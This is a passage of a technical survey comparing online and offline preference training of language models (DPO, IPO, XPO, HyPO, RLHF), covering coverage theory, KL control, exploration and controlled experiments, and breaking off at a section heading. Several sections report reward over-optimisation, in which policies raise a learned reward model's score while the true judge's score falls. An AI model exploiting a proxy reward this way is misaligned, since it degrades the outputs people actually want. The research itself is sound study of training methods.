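On-policy answers can even be worthless. Swamy and colleagues prove that in SPIN with a linear loss, the push away from the policy's own answers averages to zero, because

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]=\nabla_\theta\sum_y\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\nabla_\theta 1=0$$

On average, this version of SPIN makes the same updates as SFT on the human answers. To explain why online training succeeds, we have to identify an assumption in these proofs that fails in practice.

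### Better policies produce more informative pairs

Many explanations start from coverage, or how well the sampled answers represent those the ideal policy would give. A pair of answers helps to tell good from bad only if it contains one of each. If the policy gives a good answer with probability $p$, the share of such pairs is $2p(1-p)$. Labelling 1,000 pairs therefore gives about 20 useful comparisons when $p$ is 1 per cent, and 320 once training has raised it to 20 per cent.

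Kim and colleagues build a theory on this effect. They study policies of the form

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\theta\cdot\phi(x,y)\big)$$

where $\phi$ is a fixed list of numerical features of the answer and training adjusts only the weights $\theta$. The error $\varepsilon$ is the distance between the learned weights and those of the ideal policy.

The coverage constant $C$ is the ratio of the features' variance among the ideal policy's answers to their variance among the sampled answers. With a single feature that marks good answers, the variance is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of a good answer. If the ideal policy gives a good answer half the time, $C$ is $0.25/0.0099\approx25$ when 1 per cent of the sampled answers are good, and about 1.6 when 20 per cent are. With several features, $C$ is the largest such ratio in any direction of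 feature space. The theorem uses the largest value of $C$ for any policy within a distance $R$ of the ideal one.

In the worst case, any method confined to pairs from the starting policy needs at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ pairs. On-policy DPO needs on the order of $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, or $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ if that is larger. Leaving out constants, the argument rests on one recursion:

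$$r_{k+1}^2\approx\frac{C(r_k)}{n}$$

Here $r_k$ is the distance from the ideal weights after $k$ rounds, $n$ is the number of new pairs per round, and $C(r)$ is the worst coverage constant within distance $r$. Each round brings the policy closer to the ideal, which lowers $C$ for the next round. In this setting $C(r)$ is at most $e^{2r}$. The table uses that bound, with a starting distance of 4 and 1,000 new pairs per round.

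| Round | Distance before | Bound on $C$ | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 2,981 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 32 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 0.04 |

By the same formula, 3,000 pairs from the starting policy would reduce the distance only to 1.00, and getting to 0.04 would take about 2 million. Further rounds of 1,000 pairs hardly help, because the distance cannot fall much below $1/\sqrt n\approx0.03$. This floor produces the $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ term. On-policy sampling removes the factor $C$ from the number of pairs needed for high precision, but that number still grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$.

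The result depends on several assumptions:

- The features are fixed, and some choice of weights gives exactly the ideal policy.
- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the labeller reproduces them exactly, including their randomness.
- The ideal policy's answers vary in every feature direction.
- $C(r)$ grows regularly with distance, and rewards are bounded.
- Each batch exceeds a threshold on the order of $C$.

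The theorem describes a much simpler learner than a real language model, whose features change as it trains. The theorem's assumption of an exact labeller matters more for the puzzle, because it means that every round supplies new, accurate information about preferences, as a careful human annotator might. A reward model trained once on old comparisons supplies no such information, so the theorem does not solve the puzzle.

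Kim and colleagues also prove that good coverage can come partly from a fixed distribution. In another algorithm, half of each batch comes from the current policy and half from a distribution computed before training so that the sampled answers vary in every feature direction. Two rounds are then enough, and the number of pairs required no longer depends on $C$. Computing such a distribution for the answers of a real language model would be much harder.

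Their experiments fit the theory. On TL;DR, with a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia policy and a larger reward model labelling the pairs, on-policy DPO improved substantially over five rounds. The offline version made five passes over the first round's pairs, levelled off early and then got somewhat worse. Both runs were equally long, but the on-policy run used five times as many distinct labelled pairs, which may explain part of the difference.

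In a second experiment, Llama 3 8B Instruct started with a length-controlled win rate of 32.0 per cent on AlpacaEval 2. Three on-policy rounds raised it to 39.8, 43.2 and then 45.4 per cent. Three passes of off-policy DPO over old pairs raised it to 41.3 per cent, which is higher than after one on-policy round but lower than after two or three.

### Controlling answers outside the dataset

In *The Importance of Online Data*, Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) compare methods that learn from the same fixed preference data. They argue that offline DPO controls the policy only on answers like those in its data, while RLHF measures the KL penalty on answers sampled from the current policy.

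For example, suppose a prompt about Paris has three possible answers. The reference policy gives two polite answers, each 50 per cent of the time, and never gives the third, an insult. Both polite answers have reward 0, and $\beta=1$, so the ideal policy is the reference itself. Now suppose DPO makes a small error and learns an implicit reward of −0.1 for both polite answers. Each then has a probability of $0.5e^{-0.1}$, or 45.2 per cent, and the remaining 9.5 per cent goes to the insult. The DPO loss depends only on the difference between the two implicit rewards, which is still correct, so the loss is the same as for the ideal policy.

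The KL divergence from the reference is now infinite because the reference never produces the insult. Real language models, however, give every answer a nonzero probability. If the reference gave the insult a probability of one in a million, the divergence would be about 1 nat, which is still large for an error of 0.1.

With RLHF, the divergence has a limit. Suppose the reward model's scores lie between $-R'$ and $R'$. The trained policy must score at least as well on the KL-penalised objective as the reference policy, whose penalty is zero:

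$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]\quad\Rightarrow\quad \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\le\frac{2R'}{\beta}$$

Song and colleagues measure coverage by the largest ratio $\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$. Offline DPO and IPO have a guarantee only if this ratio is bounded for every possible policy, while RLHF needs a bound only for policies within the KL limit. In both cases, the performance loss is at most on the order of this ratio times the root mean squared error in the reward.

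The limit can be very loose. With $R'=5$ and $\beta=0.1$, it is 100 nats. Song and colleagues acknowledge that a policy with bounded KL divergence can still make some answers exponentially more likely than the reference does. They leave methods that label new answers, such as iterative DPO, to future work. Online DPO does not measure the KL penalty on fresh samples either, but it would sample the insult in nearly one in ten answers, and a competent labeller would reject it.

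To test the idea, Song and colleagues developed HyPO (hybrid preference optimization), which adds a KL penalty to offline DPO and computes it on fresh, unlabelled answers from the policy. On TL;DR, HyPO raised the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 42.2 to 46.4 per cent for Pythia 1.4B and from 44.4 to 50.5 per cent for Pythia 2.8B. The KL divergence fell from 44.9 to 27.1 for the smaller model and from 69.0 to 49.0 for the larger one. On AlpacaEval 2, a Llama 3 8B model had a length-controlled win rate of 30.7 per cent with HyPO and 28.4 per cent with DPO.

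This is direct evidence that fresh answers can help even when they add no information about preferences. The policy's own samples show where it has drifted, which offline pairs may not. HyPO still had a lower win rate on TL;DR than published results for PPO, so better control of drift probably accounts for only part of the online advantage.

### Moving probability to a few good answers

Even with good coverage, one training method may shift probability towards good answers faster than another. Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) argue in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that sampling from the current policy and pushing down the probability of bad answers both speed up this shift. They describe both as mode-seeking, meaning that training concentrates probability on some of the good answers instead of spreading it over all of them.

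The distinction comes from the two directions of the KL divergence. SFT on answers from the ideal policy $\pi^*$ minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\|\pi)$, an average over the ideal policy's answers. This is large if $\pi$ gives very low probability to any answer that $\pi^*$ often gives, so training pushes $\pi$ to cover them all, which is called mode-covering behaviour. The KL-penalised objective instead minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)$, an average over the policy's own answers. It heavily penalises the policy for giving bad answers but penalises it less for leaving out a good one. Estimating this average requires samples from the current policy.

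If each answer has its own adjustable parameter, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the logarithm of its probability by the following amounts, apart from a constant shared by all answers:

$$\text{mode-covering: }\;\eta\,\big(\pi^*(y)-\pi(y)\big)\qquad\quad \text{mode-seeking: }\;\eta\,\pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi(y)}+\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*)\right]$$

The factor $\pi(y)$ in the mode-seeking update favours answers that are already fairly likely. Suppose two Paris itineraries, A and B, are equally good, and C is poor. The table shows three steps with $\eta=1$.

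| | A (good) | B (good) | C (poor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 20.0% | 5.0% | 75.0% |
| After three mode-covering steps | 46.5% | 22.9% | 30.6% |
| After three mode-seeking steps | 62.6% | 11.8% | 25.7% |
| Ideal policy | 45.0% | 45.0% | 10.0% |

The mode-seeking updates leave less probability on the poor answer, and most of the probability they move goes to A. Both methods would eventually reach the ideal policy in this example, but developers usually stop well before then to avoid overfitting, so speed matters. The drawback is less variety, since B is still far below its ideal share.

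Lowering the probability of a rejected answer has a similar effect, because most of the lost probability goes to answers that are already likely. Tajwar and colleagues prove that, for suitable pairs, this widens the gap between chosen and rejected answers. But the lost probability may not go to the chosen answer. When they trained Pythia 1.4B with offline DPO on pairs of its own answers, both the chosen and the rejected answers became less likely. With Mistral 7B and pairs from models of different ability, the chosen answers became more likely. They attribute the difference to the larger model and the greater contrast between the answers.

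They tested these ideas on artificial tasks that reward answers of a certain length. When the reward favoured the shortest answers, which the reference policy rarely wrote, sampling more often led to faster progress and better results. On-policy DPO beat offline DPO, PPO and on-policy imitation of high-reward answers. The gap between frequent and infrequent sampling grew when most of the preference data was also unlike the reference policy's answers.

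Fresh sampling and training against bad answers made little difference when the reward favoured answers of average length. The reference policy already wrote such answers often and the preference data covered them well, and SFT on the preferred answers in a fixed dataset did about as well.

Samples can also be useful for more than one update. PPO did as well with eight updates per sample as with one, since it limits the influence of samples that have become too unlikely. Imitating the best of several samples worked better with two updates than with one, but many more updates made performance worse.

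### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues propose a different answer to their own puzzle, which is that checking a solution can be easier than producing one. This difference is called the generation-verification gap. For example, checking a route through a maze only requires seeing that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while giving directions requires knowing the right turn at every junction. A reward model gives one score to a finished answer, but DPO's implicit reward is a sum over tokens, so getting it right requires suitable probabilities at every step.

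If the gap exists, a limited set of comparisons may be enough to learn a good reward model but not a good policy. Online training first learns a fairly simple reward function and then searches for a policy that scores well under it. This excludes policies that fit the comparisons but correspond to no simple reward, whereas offline DPO has to search among those as well. The equivalence theorem still holds for perfect optimisation over identical sets of functions, but real training tends to find simple functions first, and a simple reward may correspond to a complicated policy.

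Their experiments on TL;DR used Pythia models and closely controlled the comparison between offline and online DPO. The reward model and the offline DPO policy started from the same SFT checkpoint and were trained on the same preference pairs. For online DPO, the policy wrote 25 summaries per prompt, the reward model ranked them, and the highest- and lowest-ranked summaries formed the training pair. Both methods used the DPO loss with the same settings and number of updates. Online DPO still won by about 10 to 12 points as judged by GPT-4o, and the gap stayed roughly the same with smaller fractions of the preference pairs. A round of online DPO also improved a policy already trained with offline DPO.

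They then tested several other explanations.

- **On-policy answers are valuable in themselves.** Yunhao Tang and colleagues had reached this conclusion in 2024. Swamy and colleagues object that it names no mechanism when the labels come from a reward model trained on old data.
- **Online training stays closer to the reference.** Both versions used the same form of regularisation, and the gap remained.
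- **Extra samples make optimisation easier.** Nearly tripling the number of prompts for online DPO barely improved the result.
- **Reward models benefit more from varied data.** With comparisons drawn only from the SFT policy and labelled by GPT-4o, online DPO starting from that policy roughly matched offline DPO. A round starting from the offline DPO policy still produced an improvement.
- **Reward models generalise better to new answers.** They did, but they also judged held-out comparisons from the original dataset better than DPO's implicit reward, which itself needs explaining.

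The fourth test also gives some support to the coverage argument. Relabelling the SFT policy's answers added little, but new answers helped once the policy had changed.

Two further tests were meant to close the generation-verification gap. In the first, the task was to write a two-word summary, and online DPO improved on offline DPO by at most about 1 point. In the second, the reward was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a human-written reference summary. A perfect judge would need to know every reference summary, and anyone who knew them could copy them out. Online DPO brought no improvement in this test.

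Both results fit the theory, but they also have other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full ones, so a fixed dataset covers them better. A reward model also can't predict overlap with a reference summary it wasn't given, so its labels would be poor, and poor labels would remove the online advantage under almost any theory. Smaller reward models picked the best of several summaries about as well as larger ones, which is further evidence that judging summaries is relatively easy.

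Separate reward models don't always judge better than DPO's implicit reward, as the DICE results showed. Swamy and colleagues claim only that they found less evidence against their explanation than against the others. They expect the gap to disappear with unlimited comparisons and to grow on tasks that require long-range planning.

### Answers the policy never samples

A policy cannot learn from on-policy samples about answers it never generates. If the best answer has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 sampled pairs have only a 2 per cent chance of including it. The policy may learn from the other pairs to choose among worse answers, but the labeller never sees the best answer in those pairs.

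Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024), in *Exploratory Preference Optimization*, prove how costly this can be. They construct a case with only two possible answers, in which online DPO collects one pair per round and has a substantial chance of remaining far from optimal for

$$T=\tfrac12\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{8\beta}\right)$$

rounds. This is about 134,000 rounds for $\beta=0.01$ and 36 billion for $\beta=0.005$. A small $\beta$ permits the ideal policy to favour an answer that the reference almost never gives, but it doesn't help the learner find that answer. Iterative and offline DPO fail in the same case.

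Their method, XPO, adds an exploration bonus to online DPO. In each round, the current policy writes one answer and the reference policy writes the other, $\tilde y_i$. After the labeller has compared them, XPO trains on all the pairs so far by minimising

$$\alpha\sum_i\log\pi_\theta(\tilde y_i\mid x_i)\;-\!\sum_{(x,y_w,y_l)}\!\log\sigma\big(\hat r(x,y_w)-\hat r(x,y_l)\big)$$

The second sum is the usual DPO loss. The first sum lowers the probability of the reference policy's typical answers, with a strength set by $\alpha$, which leaves more probability for unusual ones. This follows the principle of optimism in the face of uncertainty, which is to try what could be best given the evidence so far. If an unusual answer is good, the policy has found an improvement. If it is bad, the labeller's verdict becomes training data, and the DPO loss discourages similar answers.

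Xie and colleagues prove that the number of rounds XPO needs depends on coverage by the best possible data distribution, rather than by the reference policy. In the two-answer case, a sampler that picks each answer half the time covers every policy within a factor of 2, however rarely the reference gives the better answer. The proof assumes that training finds the exact minimum, which it may not do because the bonus makes the optimisation harder.

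In a test on Llama 3 8B with three rounds and two answers per prompt, XPO reached a length-controlled win rate of 29.4 per cent on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 27.3 for iterative DPO. On Arena-Hard the scores were 27.2 and 24.9. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can change a win rate by 3 to 4 points, so these differences could be due to chance.

Some bonuses fail to encourage exploration. Li, Oh and Li (2025), in *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF*, examine a bonus that trains the reward model to maximise the best achievable value of the KL-penalised objective. The reward model can do this by adding the same number to every answer's score, which changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy. They prove that, with the usual KL penalty, training with this bonus gives the same set of policies as training without it.

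XPO avoids this problem because its bonus acts directly on the probabilities of sampled answers. Li and colleagues propose a family of bonuses that most strongly encourage answers the reference model rarely produces, and report that the best of them outperformed XPO and two other methods. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) instead uses past comparisons to set its bonus, favouring kinds of answers that those comparisons cover poorly. It also reports improvements over strong online methods.

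Kim and colleagues reply that exploration methods often involve complex, impractical objectives and do not explain why switching to on-policy data alone helps so much. In their theory, ordinary sampling improves coverage by itself once the first batch is large enough. They accept that this batch must contain on the order of $C$ pairs, which is the same obstacle Xie and colleagues describe. If a good answer has a probability of 1 per cent, a few thousand pairs are enough to start the improvement. No realistic batch would be large enough for an answer with a probability of one in a billion, and the policy would need deliberate exploration or an example from another source.

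## Experiments comparing fresh samples with fixed datasets

An experiment can isolate the effect of fresh answers only if nothing else changes. OAIF's human evaluation did not isolate it, because the online runs also used a different labeller. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran a stricter test at Google DeepMind in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They used the IPO loss both online and offline, and both versions learned from the same preference data.

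### The same loss with two sources of answers

Instead of hiring raters, Tang and colleagues used an 11-billion-parameter preference model from Google's T5 family. They trained this "golden" model on human comparisons, then used it to relabel the training pairs and treated its preferences as ground truth from then on.

The offline version trained a policy directly on the relabelled pairs. The online version used the same pairs to train a second preference model, which compared two new answers from the current policy at every update. Sampling new answers therefore added no information about the golden model's preferences, a puzzle that Swamy and colleagues later stated as a theorem. The policy and the second preference model each had 770 million parameters.

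The four tasks were TL;DR summaries, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dialogues, and comparisons from Chat Arena, a public site where users judge two chatbots side by side. Before preference training, Tang and colleagues ran SFT on both answers from every pair. The policy's initial outputs therefore resembled the dataset, which removed most of the initial shift and left mainly the gradual shift.

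Because of over-optimisation, quality first rises and then falls as training continues, so a comparison of final checkpoints would have depended on when each run stopped. The researchers therefore compared policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT policy, treating this distance as a budget. The golden model judged each policy's answers to 2,048 training prompts against those of a fixed opponent, which had been trained online with the golden model as its labeller.

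At equal KL divergence, the online version generally had a higher win rate than the offline version. Its best checkpoint was better on all four tasks, with a larger lead on summaries and helpfulness than on the other two. Better tuning can't explain this advantage, because the offline results came from a search over learning rates, penalties and training lengths, while the online runs used a single setting.

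### Replaying the online data out of order

Tang and colleagues then tested five explanations, starting with coverage. An online run samples from a series of policies, so its data may cover a wider range of answers. To test this, they saved all of the roughly 128,000 labeled pairs from an online run. Offline training on these pairs in their original order repeats the online run, apart from small numerical differences in the hardware, because it starts from the same policy and makes the same updates.

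They then shuffled the pairs and trained again. The prompts, answers and labels were the same, but the shuffled run did little better than ordinary offline training, so wider coverage alone can't explain the online advantage. A better labeller, the explanation Zhang, Zhou and Cai favoured for iterative DPO, can't explain it alone either, because the shuffled pairs also carried the second preference model's labels.

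Shuffling breaks the match between each pair and the policy that learns from it. An early update may compare two polished answers that the policy cannot yet write, and a late update may penalise a mistake that the policy no longer makes.

When Tang and colleagues shuffled the data slightly, performance stayed the same, and it dropped markedly only with heavier shuffling. Chat Arena was a partial exception to the main result, because even the fully shuffled run came close to the online one. Order seems to have mattered little there once the dataset contained the right answers.

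### Excellent answers that did not help

A second possible explanation is that the answers in the fixed dataset were not good enough. To test this, Tang and colleagues used the policy from the end of the online run to generate two new answers to each prompt, then labeled them with the golden model. Offline training on these pairs improved the SFT policy only slightly, even after 20,000 updates, and the trained policy remained far worse than the one that generated the data.

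The Paris example suggests why. Suppose the SFT policy usually recommends the countryside, while the strong policy always recommends Notre-Dame. Pairs from the strong policy compare one Notre-Dame answer with another, so training on them may favor accurate opening hours, but no pair lowers the probability of the countryside answer. In theory, IPO should greatly lower the probability of any answer that would lose to nearly all the strong policy's answers. The proof assumes that every possible answer can appear in the data, and Tang and colleagues suspect that this assumption is what fails.

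Two more datasets support this interpretation. One paired answers from the SFT policy with answers from the online policy after 800 updates. The other paired answers from the online policy after 800 and 4,000 updates, so its answers were better but still differed clearly in quality. Only the first dataset worked well, and it was not consistently better than the original pairs, which also resembled the SFT policy's answers. A fixed dataset seems to need at least one answer per pair that the policy might write when training begins.

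### Better judges, worse writers

The third explanation concerns classification. A policy's implicit reward can rank two answers, and this ranking can be compared with the golden model's. The second preference model agreed with the golden model on roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the training pairs, depending on the task, while the offline policies peaked at about 70 per cent. The preference model was also more accurate on the online policy's new answers, but its accuracy fell as the policy moved away from the original data, which helps explain why online training eventually over-optimises too.

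Among the offline runs, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between how well a policy ranked answers and how well it wrote them. The online policies wrote the best answers but ranked the dataset's pairs correctly only about half the time, no better than guessing. No policy ranked its own answers significantly better than chance.

A policy trained online has little opportunity to become a good classifier, because once it learns to separate two kinds of answer, it writes fewer of the worse kind, and the next batch contains different comparisons. Offline training can raise classification accuracy without making good answers more likely. In these experiments, the dataset's chosen answers became less probable under every method, a displacement that pairwise losses permit, and the drop was steepest offline.

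Tang and colleagues next replaced IPO with SFT on the winner of each pair, to see whether pairwise losses were the problem. Online training still beat offline training on two tasks, with Chat Arena again the exception, but this time training on the shuffled data worked about as well as training online. This shows that the order of the data matters much more for the pairwise loss than for SFT. The reason may be that a good answer is still worth imitating after the policy has changed, while a rejected answer is useful mainly while the policy might still write it, though the experiment doesn't test this directly.

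The final experiments used larger policies, of 3 and 11 billion parameters, with the same second preference model. As the policies grew, the gap between online and offline training narrowed only slowly. The gap between online training and shuffled replay closed faster on two of three tasks, so the exact order of the training data may matter less for larger models. Even the 11-billion-parameter policy is small by current standards.

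### Refreshing every update, or every hundred

Lanchantin and colleagues tested staleness on a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, by varying how often they updated the copy of the policy that generated answers. Their offline run also used the model's own answers, so the comparison measures only the effect of the policy gradually shifting away from the model that wrote them. They trained separate models for mathematics, where answers were checked automatically, and for general instructions, where a reward model scored them.

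The table shows percentage accuracy on three mathematics tests, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 and the score on Arena-Hard. GPT-4o judged the last two.

| Training | Math500 | NuminaMath | AMC23 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 47.4 | 33.9 | 23.7 | 21.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7 | 36.4 | 28.8 | 38.3 | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 100 updates | 58.9 | 39.3 | 35.1 | – | – |
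| DPO, every 10 updates | 57.2 | 39.4 | 31.4 | 59.4 | 43.0 |
| DPO, every 5 updates | – | – | – | 60.7 | 49.8 |
| DPO, every update | 58.7 | 39.6 | 32.9 | 60.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1 | 38.8 | 33.6 | 55.0 | 54.3 |

Offline DPO achieved a little over half of online DPO's gain on Math500 and a little under half on NuminaMath and AlpacaEval 2. In mathematics, checking a final answer doesn't become less reliable as the policy changes, so the labels were equally good for both methods, and fresh answers still helped.

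On mathematics, refreshing the answers every 100 updates worked as well as refreshing them at every update, given standard errors of 1 to 2 points on Math500. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that light shuffling does no harm. On Arena-Hard, refreshing every 10 updates scored 7 points lower than refreshing at every update when GPT-4o was the judge, but less than 2 points lower when GPT-4 Turbo was. The choice of judge also changed the size of the main result. With GPT-4 Turbo as judge, the AlpacaEval 2 win rate was 53.2 per cent for offline DPO and 83.1 per cent for online DPO.

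Online DPO and GRPO scored similarly on mathematics, and each led on one of the instruction benchmarks with GPT-4o as the judge. With fresh answers, the choice between a pairwise loss and a policy-gradient method therefore mattered less than the choice between fresh and fixed data. Some of the DPO runs also updated the reference policy, which weakens the overall penalty and may explain part of their gain.

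### Three rounds at 70 billion parameters

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-aware Preference Optimization*, made a similar comparison on a much larger model. Unlike DPO's loss, theirs accounts for how much better the winning answer was, by fitting the difference between two answers' implicit rewards to the difference between their scores from a reward model.

The researchers, all at Nvidia, used a 340-billion-parameter reward model both as labeller and as final judge, so their results measure how well each method optimises a given labeller, not how much people would like the answers. In the offline version, the starting policy generated all the answers for a round before training, while in the online version the current policy generated four answers per prompt at each update. After each round, the trained policy became the new starting policy and reference.

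The table gives the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model's win rate against its SFT starting point, on ordinary chat prompts and on the AlpacaEval prompts.

| Round | Chat, offline | Chat, online | AlpacaEval, offline | AlpacaEval, online |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.9% | 85.7% | 79.3% | 85.5% |
| 2 | 85.2% | 88.3% | 88.1% | 88.0% |
| 3 | 90.3% | 90.1% | 92.2% | 93.8% |

Online training was clearly ahead after one round, although it had used at most 16,000 prompts and the offline version had used 120,000. After three rounds, the win rates were nearly equal, but this exaggerates the convergence because a win rate has less room to grow as it nears 100 per cent. The gap in average reward halved on the chat prompts, from 0.16 to 0.08, but stayed at about 0.1 on the AlpacaEval prompts. Each 70B experiment was also run only once. Still, refreshing the data three times achieved most of the improvement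 that continuous sampling did.

These online runs had direct access to the judge, which is not possible when the judge is a person. The researchers therefore repeated a single round of online training with a reward model, trained on the fixed preference pairs, in place of the judge. The 70B policy beat its SFT starting point only 52.2 per cent of the time on the AlpacaEval prompts, while offline training with the judge's labels reached 81.0 per cent. For the 8B model, the figures were 58.5 and 72.3 per cent. During online training, the learned reward kept rising while the judge's reward fell.

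This contradicts Tang and colleagues' result, in which online policies won with a learned labeller. A weaker labeller doesn't obviously explain the difference. The 70B reward model was about a fifth of the size of the judge it imitated, while Tang and colleagues' second preference model was a fourteenth of the size of their judge. However, their second model read both answers together instead of scoring each separately, which may have made it harder to exploit. The Nvidia researchers suspect that simply training a reward model on the preference pairs isn't enough.

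### Models that learned more from other models' answers

In all the experiments so far, the fixed answers came from the starting policy or closely resembled the answers it would give. In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) used fixed answers from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of answers written by other models. They labelled both the fixed and the fresh pairs with PairRM, a small preference model. They then ran two rounds of DPO on three models from 2023 and 2024, trying every order of fixed and fresh data. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

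| Round 1 | Round 2 | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Zephyr 7B | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | – | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Fixed | – | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Fresh | – | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| Fixed | Fixed | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| Fixed | Fresh | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Fresh | Fixed | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Fresh | Fresh | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

Llama 3 gained more from its own answers in every case. Zephyr, which had been through SFT but no preference training, gained more than twice as much from the fixed answers as from its own in the first round. After that round its own answers worked better, and training on fixed data and then fresh data beat two rounds of fresh data by 14 points. Phi-2 also did better on fixed data, but the differences were small, and one standard error is about 0.8 points at a win rate near 5 per cent on 805 prompts.

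Sun and colleagues explain this pattern with two stages. In the "preference injection" stage, the policy rarely produces good answers, so training needs varied examples from other sources. In the "preference fine-tuning" stage, the policy produces good answers often enough to learn from comparisons between them, and their quality matters more than their variety. This explanation is close to coverage theory, in which on-policy training succeeds only if the first batch contains enough good answers.

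To separate the effect of variety from that of freshness, they also trained Zephyr on a third set of answers, written by Llama 3 8B Instruct. These were better than the UltraFeedback answers but less varied, and were off-policy for Zephyr. In the first round, the Llama answers raised the win rate by 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a round on UltraFeedback, the Llama answers added 8.6 points, while more UltraFeedback data added only 3.0. Both results fit the two-stage account.

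Sun and colleagues also propose a test for choosing which data to train on next. For each prompt, the labeller compares each of two answers from the current policy with each of two from the fixed dataset, making four comparisons. If the policy's answers win more than half of all comparisons, the policy should train on its own answers, and otherwise on the fixed ones. In their theory, the source to use is the one closer to an ideal distribution that ranks answers as the labeller does. Counting wins identifies that source if each source makes its own answers more likely than the other's.

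The Llama 3 policy's share of wins was 0.62 at the start. Zephyr's was 0.40, rising to 0.66 after a round on fixed data, and Phi-2's never exceeded 0.25. In each of these cases, the test correctly identified which data worked better. It failed for Zephyr after a first round on fresh data. The share of 0.58 favoured fresh data, but training on fixed data then gained 8.5 points and training on fresh data 5.5. When Sun and colleagues adjusted for length, the policy's answers won only 46 per cent of comparisons, so the labeller's preference for longer answers may have caused the error.

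The account also generally held for two more small models and for the SLiC loss, with one serious exception. In one SLiC run with Llama 3, after a first round on fixed data, the test result favoured fresh data with a share of 0.66, but the win rate then fell from 28.9 to 12.7 per cent. Comparing answers does not predict such instability in training.

### The quality of the chosen answer

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, found that the quality of the chosen answer in a pair mattered more than that of the rejected one. They collected five answers to each of about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, ranked them with a reward model, and trained the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B on different combinations. When they always rejected the worst answer and raised the chosen one from second worst to best, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 25.8 to 36.5 per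 cent. When they always chose the best answer and raised the rejected one from worst to second best, the win rate fell only from 36.5 to 33.6 per cent.

Their theory explains part of this asymmetry. If the chosen and rejected answers to a prompt come independently from distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the policy that minimises the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

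An answer that is rare among the chosen answers gets a low probability almost regardless of how common it is among the rejected ones. Making the rejected answers worse therefore changes little. If $\beta=1$ and the rejected answers come from the reference policy, the trained policy is exactly $\pi_w$, so it can't do better than the chosen answers.

Pan and colleagues also study a half-online case, in which the chosen answers stay fixed and the current policy writes the rejected ones, as in SPIN. While the implicit rewards are small, the weight in the DPO gradient stays close to one half. The push away from the policy's own answers then averages to zero, for the reason that Swamy and colleagues gave for the linear loss. What remains is approximately

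$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\;\approx\;\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(-\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_w}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big)\Big)$$

This is approximately SFT on the chosen answers with a small KL penalty, though the approximation weakens as the weight falls during training. In practice, the two methods still gave similar results. On UltraFeedback, further SFT on the best answers reached 35.8 per cent and half-online DPO reached 37.6 per cent.

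Fresh rejected answers did help, however. When Pan and colleagues mixed them into an otherwise fixed dataset as 10 per cent of the data, the win rate rose from 34.5 to 39.4 per cent with high-quality chosen answers and from 25.8 to 27.7 per cent with low-quality ones. Increasing the share to 20 per cent brought no further gain. The 4.9-point rise with high-quality chosen answers is larger than the effect of varying the quality of fixed rejected answers, so whether the policy might write a rejected answer may matter more than how bad the answer is.

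Better demonstrations can also remove much of the apparent benefit of preference training. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) examined a then-common recipe in which a weaker teacher such as GPT-3.5 wrote the answers for SFT, and a stronger model such as GPT-4 then labelled preferences for DPO or reinforcement learning. They found that nearly all the gain from the second stage came from using a labeller stronger than the teacher. Plain SFT on answers by GPT-4 did better than the existing two-stage pipelines. Evaluations of online methods that use a strong judge should therefore include a baseline of SFT on answers written by that judge.

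### When sampling during training gained nothing

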